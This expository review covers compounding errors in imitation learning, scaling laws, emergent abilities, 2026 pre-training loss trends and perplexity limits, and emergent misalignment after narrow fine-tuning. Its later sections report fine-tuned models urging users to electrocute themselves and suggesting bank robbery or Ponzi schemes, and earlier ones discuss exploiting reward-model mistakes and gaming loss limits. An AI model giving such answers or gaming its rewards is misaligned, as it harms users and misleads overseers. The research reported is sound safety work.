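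Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad the accumulation can get. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and T the number of steps. An error at step t can lead the learner into unfamiliar situations and spoil all the T − t steps that remain. There are T steps at which this can happen, and each can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of extra mistakes is at most

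$$T^2\varepsilon$$

With an error rate of one in 10,000, this is at most 1 extra mistake in a 100-step task, but up to 100 in a 1,000-step task.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some tasks do behave like this, citing an example by Kääriäinen in which the learner predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. With the same error rate, the formula for that example gives about 0.5 mistakes in 100 steps and 47 in 1,000. If the learner always saw the correct previous output, it would make only 0.1 mistakes in 1,000 steps.

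The learner's extra losses grow much more slowly if the demonstrator could recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. If each mistake then loses the learner at most u points, its extra losses total at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches. To lower that rate, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger. The learner acts, the demonstrator labels each situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the examples so far. These examples include situations at the edge of the road, so the learner learns to steer back.

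### When errors need not grow with length

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training, which the writers of web text are not. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that fixed demonstrations can be enough if the learner uses cross-entropy loss and its class of possible models includes the expert. They compared the learner with the expert over whole demonstrations, not step by step.

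To see why this helps, suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that one candidate model makes a random error once in 10,000 steps. A hundred demonstrations of 100 steps each have a 37% chance of revealing no error. At 1,000 steps each, the chance falls to about 0.005%. So although a model has more opportunities to go wrong on a longer task, the longer demonstrations also make a faulty model easier to rule out.

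The two effects can cancel out. For an expert who always acts the same way, the guaranteed limit on the loss of performance depends on two conditions:

| | Same weights at every step | Separate weights for each step |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole task, on a fixed scale | Does not grow with length | Grows in proportion to length |
| Points at every step | Grows in proportion to length | Grows with the square of length |

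A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the left-hand column applies. Some growth in the lower row is natural, since a longer task has more points to lose.

People do not always write the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues proved that when experts act partly at random in this way and every step is scored, growth with the square of length is unavoidable in the worst case. The growth becomes proportional to length under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. When the whole text gets a single score, the guarantee in Rohatgi and colleagues still does not depend on length.

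Experiments supported the theory. Models learned to control a simulated walking robot and to play the Atari game BeamRider from demonstrations of different lengths. Once scores were adjusted for length, the models did not fall further behind the expert on longer tasks. The performance of transformers at generating text also depended little on length, although Foster and colleagues describe those results as more nuanced.

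The weak point is the assumption that the model class includes the expert, because no network of limited size can exactly represent everyone who writes on the web. When this assumption fails, minimizing cross-entropy can lead to the wrong model.

Suppose there are only two candidate models, and each text is 1,000 tokens long. The first matches the true distribution on 999 texts out of 1,000 but has an excess loss of 10 bits per token on the other, so its excess loss averages 10 bits per text. The second is slightly wrong everywhere, with an excess loss of 0.005 bits per token, or 5 bits per text. Training would select the second, although the first would almost always write a flawless text. If the texts were ten tokens long, training would still select the second, but this would matter little because the second model's excess loss would be only 0.05 bits per text.

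Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this happens in general. They measured the distance between the learned and true distributions over whole texts. Even if the model class contains a model very close to the true distribution, minimizing cross-entropy may produce one whose squared distance is larger by a factor proportional to the length of the text. In the worst case, changing the penalty on individual tokens cannot remove this factor.

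The training data contain enough information to avoid it, but the method the researchers describe for doing so takes too much computation to be practical. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can keep the factor constant as texts get longer, even for a simple class of models with fixed features. For a vocabulary of two tokens, an efficient method can divide the factor by any chosen constant, though a larger constant takes more computation.

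These are worst-case results, so they do not predict how quickly a real language model's errors accumulate. But they do show that the accumulated error depends on the error at each step and the length of the output. A larger network can reduce the error at each step by coming closer to the true distribution.

### The path-star task

These arguments all concern what happens to small errors in a model that has learned to predict well. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a simple task on which next-token training fails to produce an accurate predictor.

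The model reads a randomly ordered list of connections between numbered points. Several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the one that ends at a given goal. Suppose the central point is 12, the goal is 63 and the right path is 12, 40, 7, 63. A person can solve this easily by working backwards, since only 7 leads to 63, and only 40 leads to 7.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier method. When the model has to predict 7, its input already includes 40 from the answer, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 40. The same trick works for every later point and fails only for 40 itself, because several connections start at 12. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this trick a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that reacted to its trainer's cues.

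Once the model has learned the cheat, it gets almost no error signal from the later points, much as a classifier that has learned a shortcut can have little left to learn. The first choice still has a high loss, but the model can only get it right by learning the whole backward search at once. If each of ten steps could use any of ten operations, there would be 10 billion combinations, and nearly all the wrong ones would look equally bad. More training data would not help, because the cheat works on every example.

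The experiments confirmed this. The researchers trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which is not a transformer, on 200,000 examples each. The models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right path about as often as random guessing would, which is 20% of the time with five paths. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

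Two changes to the training helped. In the first, the model wrote the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, and even networks trained from scratch then solved the task. The second replaced the visible part of the answer with uninformative tokens, so the model had to predict all the points from the graph alone. With this change, the model solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases it could not fit even the training data.

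Both changes still train the model to imitate the same paths, so the failure comes from predicting left to right with the answer in view, not from imitation itself. Training text that works through the steps before giving the answer can also avoid the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that earlier theoretical work had shown this for other multi-step tasks. But people often publish a conclusion without the reasoning that led to it, and a model trained on such text may learn the cheat.

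### Jokes and other creative tasks

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to tasks with many right answers. One example is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever makes it up has to think of "sneakers" first and then find the two ideas it connects, but the word comes last in the text.

In an abstract version, the model learns from groups of three points, two "siblings" followed by their shared "parent", and then has to produce new groups. In another, it has to produce triangles, which are three points all connected to one another. The score is the share of outputs that follow the rule, are not in the training data and do not repeat one another.

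Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion weights, scored higher on all four of the study's tasks when it learned to predict several tokens at once, and it copied fewer of its training examples. Diffusion models, which also learn by imitation, also did better than next-token predictors. Next-token training taught the models something on these tasks, unlike on the path-star task, but it used the data less efficiently. Putting the parent first should make the sibling task easier, but no reordering helps with the triangle task, because each point depends on both of the others.

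The researchers also put a random string in front of each training example. With a new random string in the prompt, the model produced varied answers even when it always chose the most probable token, and it was about as creative as with ordinary random sampling. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the string lets the model settle on one idea in advance. Without it, the probabilities for the first word have to average over every joke the model might tell. The same obstacle appeared in the hash example, where training discouraged the model from choosing a text before it wrote the code.

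### Tasks that take many hours

If errors accumulated as fast as the simplest calculation implies, language models could not finish long projects. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, tests this with the time horizon. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers record how long skilled people take to complete tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

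According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer tasks as models improved. By February 2026, METR put the longest time horizon at about 14.5 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 was less dependable than this figure suggests, since it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about an hour.

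Suppose a model writes 500,000 tokens during a 14.5-hour task. If every error were fatal and independent of the others, a 50% success rate would require an error rate of about one in 720,000 tokens. The models probably make many more errors than this and correct most of them. An agent that runs its own program can read the error message and fix the mistake.

These results do not show what imitation can do alone, because the systems had also undergone reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the consequences of its own output. Growth was about threefold a year before 2024 and has recently been about tenfold a year, and *METR Time Horizons* (2026) links this speed-up to the growing use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check answers. It warns that progress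 may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check, and these are also the tasks where a model gets the least help in noticing its own mistakes.

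## What can be predicted about each kind of system

Before training a model, developers can forecast its loss fairly well, whether it is a classifier or a model trained by imitation. They also know every answer a classifier can give, because they write its list of labels, but nobody has a complete list of what a large language model can do. Developers can't be sure how either model will respond to a particular new input, although the classifier's answer will be one of its labels.

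### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one for next-token predictors in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 of them:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the uncertainty in the text that would remain even for a perfect model, and they estimated it at 1.69 nats per token. The other two terms are the loss added by the network's limited size and by the limited training data. The fitted values were A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies the formula to two real models and two imaginary ones.

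| | Weights | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times Chinchilla | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to N times D. The formula gives a lower loss for Chinchilla, which is smaller but learned from almost five times as much text, and Chinchilla did perform better. Multiplying both its weights and its tokens by ten takes 100 times the computation and lowers the predicted loss by 0.12. The next hundredfold increase in computation lowers it by only 0.06.

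Such forecasts have worked for real products. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of OpenAI's own code, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Classifiers follow similar curves, so a predictable loss is not unique to imitation. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) found that error fell as a power of the amount of training data in both image classification and language modelling.

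The formula's constants apply to one combination of network design, method of choosing data and method of splitting text into tokens. The formula can't predict when somebody will find a better combination. Nobody can measure E directly, so researchers have to extrapolate the curve to estimate how much more loss can be removed.

### A fixed list of answers

An engineer who installs a filter for toxic comments knows that it will return only "toxic" or "acceptable". The engineer can also predict its accuracy, as long as the comments keep coming from the same source. If the filter is right on 95% of 10,000 test comments chosen randomly from that source, its true accuracy there is very probably between 94.6% and 95.4%.

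This estimate does not cover comments from another website. Accuracy on ordinary test data sometimes predicts accuracy after a shift, as it did almost perfectly for the models that Taori and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2, but checking this requires labelled examples of the shifted data. On the CelebA portraits, however, the standard classifier was slightly more accurate than the generative one on ordinary data and far less accurate on the worst group, so a developer who had only the ordinary test set would have picked the wrong one. Developers therefore know what task a classifier will perform, but not how well it will perform it on data from a new source.

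### The dispute over emergent abilities

It is hard to predict which tasks a language model will be able to do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%, even though the loss fell smoothly as the models grew. The paper also points out that a model with open-ended inputs can have abilities that nobody discovers until a user asks for them.

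Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability:

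| Each digit right | Loss per digit | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 nats | 33% |
| 95% | 0.05 nats | 77% |

The model gets steadily better at the individual digits of a sum, but a test that accepts only complete answers shows almost no improvement and then a sudden rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its sums, the improvement looked gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two metrics, both all-or-nothing or close to it.

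The reply removes much of the mystery but solves only part of the practical problem, because people who use a model for arithmetic need all five digits to be right. A developer could have predicted the ability only by deciding beforehand to test addition and score it digit by digit. OpenAI did something similar for programming when it used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of coding problems. This method works for abilities that someone has thought to measure.

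Some sharp changes may also be real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues reported that scores on several tests stayed near chance until the pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth metrics. Models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same. If this held generally, the loss would be a good guide to ability, once someone had measured the loss at which each ability appears.

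### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI released much better data on that question. The data cover the base models behind 13 systems since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argued that progress in compression is the thing to watch, because most of what AI developers do is harness the intelligence that comes from training a better compressor. The second column below gives the main figures as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the other two columns convert them.

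| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, and the typical probability is one divided by the perplexity. These perplexities are low because much of a computer program is easy to predict from what comes before. The difference between GPT-4 and the mathematical model is 0.15 nats per token, which adds up to 150 nats, or 216 bits, over a 1,000-token program. On average, the later model therefore gives the whole program a probability 2²¹⁶ times as high.

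A loss of 0.76 does not indicate whether a model can do mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "Not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for the range around 0.69 also gives a loss but no particular ability. An older comment in the forum thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline* similarly objected that GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, had nothing to do with its impact.

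Raschka finds it fascinating how closely log-perplexity still tracks performance in actual use, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But an average over one collection of text can hide large differences in how well a model predicts particular parts of it. For example, a model that learns to add will predict the closing balances in a ledger better, but its overall loss will hardly change. This is why Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *Paloma*, split their test of language models into 546 domains instead of reporting one figure. OpenAI's figure measures how well a model predicts OpenAI's code, which leaves open how well the model would handle medical advice or poetry.

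### The drop in 2026

Even the loss itself may be hard to extrapolate, because its published trend steepened sharply in February 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis they wrote for METR with Tom Cunningham. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The step from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but takes less than one at the later rate. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since given a range of four to ten times for the speedup, depending on how one fits the trend.

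A scaling law with fixed constants predicts the opposite, since each further reduction takes more computation than the last. So either OpenAI's recipe improved, or its computation grew very fast, or the measurement is misleading. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges the set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely but possible.

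The other doubt is whether the graph corrects for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model's log-perplexity rises from 0.91 to 0.96. Without a correction, the graph would understate progress around 2024, which would make the early part of the curve too flat and exaggerate the bend. But the tokenizer change could not by itself cause the fall in 2026.

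Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would help them on this test in particular. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some evidence against this. Across 19 open-weight models, log-perplexity on code correlated strongly with log-perplexity on web text and on a mixture of other material, and which of the three was used hardly affected the study's main result. But OpenAI's training data may have changed in ways that those models' data did not.

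The simplest explanation of the bend may be a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, almost exactly when the line bends. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't claim to know this is right, but calls it the null hypothesis and thinks METR should have included it.

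Anthropic's data allow a rough check. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in reply to Pachocki. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which has a much lower loss. Each company uses its own code as the test, so only the slopes are comparable. Techkoll reports from METR's updated analysis that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

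This is roughly what one would expect if OpenAI was catching up. But Anthropic seems to have sped up too, without a comparable pause first, so a delay at OpenAI probably isn't the whole explanation. Better recipes may also be part of it. 机器之心 also quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less, which is lower than people tend to assume.

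Forecasts depend on what explains the fall. If the new rate continues, a model at 0.76 will reach 0.69 in five or six months. If the fall was a one-time catch-up and the old rate returns, it will take about three years. There are too few data points since February to tell which is right.

### Similar loss, different abilities

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out much of what a finished system can do. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. The disagreement is over Pachocki's proposal that developers set common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, which they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan's main objection is that the loss ignores reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these examples, with scores from Anthropic's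 internal index of general capability:

| | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, and Lorica attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Du and colleagues found that models with equal losses had equal abilities, but they studied models before this kind of reinforcement learning, and their finding does not carry over to models trained with it.

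Ivanov estimated how large this effect is in open-weight reasoning models. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed log-perplexity. The best open-weight models of the period improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace would remain if log-perplexity stopped falling (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The two inputs together explained 90% of the variation in scores, but the sample was only 19 models from an 18-month period, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate also can't show how fast developers would improve post-training if a limit left them nothing else to work on.

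A model's loss can also drop sharply without its measured ability rising any faster. OpenAI's loss fell sharply in 2026, but two indexes of ability, Epoch's and one of METR's own, show no matching change in trend. Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note on 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict a token and in how well they use many output tokens to solve a problem. On the indexes, a model can write as much as it needs, so getting better at using tokens can raise its score even when its loss hardly changes.

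In the list of prime factors, a base model has to predict "89" straight after "8,633 =", and the loss measures how well it does that in one step. A reasoning model can try one prime after another before it answers. Pachocki notes that this kind of step-by-step reasoning doesn't lower a model's perplexity. If OpenAI made most of its progress in reasoning before 2026 and more of it in prediction afterwards, its total progress could have been steady even though the improvement in loss was not. The note presents this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

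The rate at which models improve can also change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* breaks the Epoch index down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when its reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both changes have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of its four measures. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, showed none. WeirdML V2 allows five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. A forecaster would thus need to know what developers will train for next, which can't be read from past trends.

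凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's remaining objections to using the loss as a limit. Kaplan says developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. They would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where Kaplan sees a greater risk that models depart from what people intend. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

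*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme case of such gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover add that a company might switch to another imitation objective, such as masked prediction or predicting several tokens at once, which would make it unclear what counts as cheating. They would still welcome a limit on perplexity as one rule among several.

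One problem that Pachocki's post concedes is that the floor, the lowest loss any predictor could reach, is unknown. If the uncertainty in OpenAI's code sets that floor at 0.6 nats per token, the step from 0.91 to 0.76 removed 48% of GPT-4's reducible loss. If the floor is 0.3, the same step removed only 25%. The published figures fit either case, so we can't tell from them how much better a predictor could become.

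### One new input

Averages are little help in predicting what a model will do with one particular photograph or request. A very small change to a photograph can change a classifier's answer. In an example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change too faint for people to see, it labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

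Because the list of answers is short, one can sometimes prove that this will not happen. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a way to do it. A program adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a share of at least p, no change to the picture smaller than

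$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in a picture of AlexNet's input size alters each value by less than half of one of the usual 256 brightness levels, so the proof covers only tiny changes. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that the answer is right, and it does not cover unfamiliar settings, such as a cow on a beach.

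A language model has too many possible answers to list. A developer can compute the probability of any one of them by running the model, but usually samples one at random. In practice, the developer can ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often the answer is right.

A score from single tries doesn't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time or at random. Suppose a model gets 97% of a set of questions right on one try. If it always fails on the same 3%, it also gets 97% right five times in a row. If it instead has a 3% chance of failing on any question at each try, it gets only about 86% right five times in a row. A developer can find the questions the model always fails and give them to someone else, but can't do this when the failures are random, because any question may go wrong.

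## What narrow training does to a broadly trained model

Nearly all the language models that people use learned first by broad imitation and then from narrower signals: demonstrations of good answers, people's choices between answers, and rewards for solving problems. These signals cover only a small part of what the model can do, so developers depend on the changes carrying over to other situations as intended. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the effects of some narrow training spread much further than researchers expected, while the effects of other narrow training hardly spread at all.

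### Demonstrations, preferences and checkable answers

Fine-tuning on demonstrations continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of texts. Each text pairs a user's request with a good answer, and usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. The loss depends on every word of that answer, so it penalises a different answer, even one that is just as good.

Judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choice. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

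$$p(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If a reward model scores two answers 2 and 1, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is about 73%. This is a softmax over the two scores, as in a two-class classifier, and the model is trained with the usual cross-entropy loss. A reward model is therefore discriminative, and it can learn shortcuts like any other classifier. If people usually pick the longer of two answers, length alone will predict many of their choices.

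Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The model writes several answers to a request, and training makes those that score above average more probable and the rest less probable. This reinforces any high-scoring answer, including one that exploits a mistake in the reward model. A filter for toxic comments classifies whatever people happen to write, but here training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. Developers often limit this by penalizing the language model for moving far from the starting model.

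In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, so training doesn't need a reward model. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives the right attempts a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight attempts are right, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing more from the problem, much as a classifier learns little from a photograph it already labels correctly and with confidence. This kind of training probably accounts for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o.

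| Training signal | What it rewards | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | The demonstrator's exact words | How the model handles other requests |
| Reward model | A higher score than the model's other answers | The wording, and how the model handles other requests |
| Checkable answers | A correct final answer | The reasoning, the style, and how the model handles other requests |

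### How a narrow signal can spread

A base model may be, as janus proposed, a simulator that can continue the text of many characters. If so, fine-tuning can change both a single skill and the character the model usually writes.

Imagine a model that writes as a helpful assistant 99.9% of the time and as a villain 0.1% of the time. When asked for a program, the assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time and the villain 50% of the time. Overall, the model writes insecure code about 1.05% of the time, so its loss on an example of insecure code is 4.6 nats. If fine-tuning on such examples raises the villain's share to 50%, the probability of insecure code rises to 25.5% and the loss falls to 1.4 nats. Suppose the villain also gives harmful answers to 60% of medical questions, and the assistant never does. The same fine-tuning then raises the share of harmful medical answers from 0.06% to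 30%, although its data contained no medical questions.

The model could have reached the same training loss if the assistant had started writing insecure code about a quarter of the time without changing its answers to medical questions. Which of these two solutions the model learns therefore depends on what it already represents and which change is easier to make.

The example also suggests a control in which users ask for insecure code for a computer security class. A helpful assistant would supply it as readily as a villain would, so making the villain more common would not lower the loss.

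### Training on insecure code

Betley and colleagues found such an effect by accident in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these answers included telling users to electrocute themselves and recommending violence as a way to make quick money. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code framed as educational. The educational version is the important control because the code was still insecure and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed.

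Narrow training can cause broad misalignment even when the data contains no code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the incorrect sets made it broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. After learning bad advice about cars, the model was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training was affected about as strongly, so the cause is not simply that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training.

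Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They trained each on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and sampled 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. After training on good answers in the same fields, the figure was between 0% and 0.4%. Most answers from the affected models were still harmless, even though researchers had chosen the questions because they invite harmful answers.

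### Evidence for a change of character

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and tested whether strengthening each one made the original model misaligned. The most effective feature responds to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona". Several of the next most effective features concerned sarcasm. Weakening the toxic persona feature in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

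The researchers' explanation resembles the villain example. A base model learns many characters from its training text, and strengthening one of them lowers the loss on bad advice but also brings out the rest of that character's behaviour. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron of fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the base model, and likewise concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pre-training.

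When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before any harmful answers showed up in the tests. They could also reverse the effect by retraining the model on good examples. GPT-4o's misalignment fell to 0.1% after 35 small training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% after 35 steps on good health advice. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code. It had lost most of its general misalignment but kept more of its skill at writing insecure code, as one would expect if the two are partly separate.

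Vetter and colleagues found similar features in the open models. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, far more than fine-tuning had. Strengthening features picked at random from those that had shifted most had almost no effect. Among a million web documents, the ones that activated the harmful features most were stories about villains and domination.

In their last step, fine-tuning on those stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had generated from the same stories did. Wang and colleagues also found no clear effect from text written by people, except in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become somewhat incoherent. A possible reason is that a model learns how villains talk from a story about a villain, but learns how the assistant talks from answers to users'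 requests. Vetter and colleagues suggest that either the structure of the answers or the phrasing of machine-written text could explain the difference, but their experiment does not separate the two.

### Disputes about the mechanism

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used models' representations before fine-tuning to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the centre of the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the centre. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers instead told a model in its prompt to act evil, distance made no difference. They reject the idea that the fine-tuned model switches to an evil character.

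They also rewrote the training examples in another format while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into a program that returned the same advice. This cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment was similar in models trained on medical and on financial advice (a cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but unrelated in models trained on medical advice and on insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

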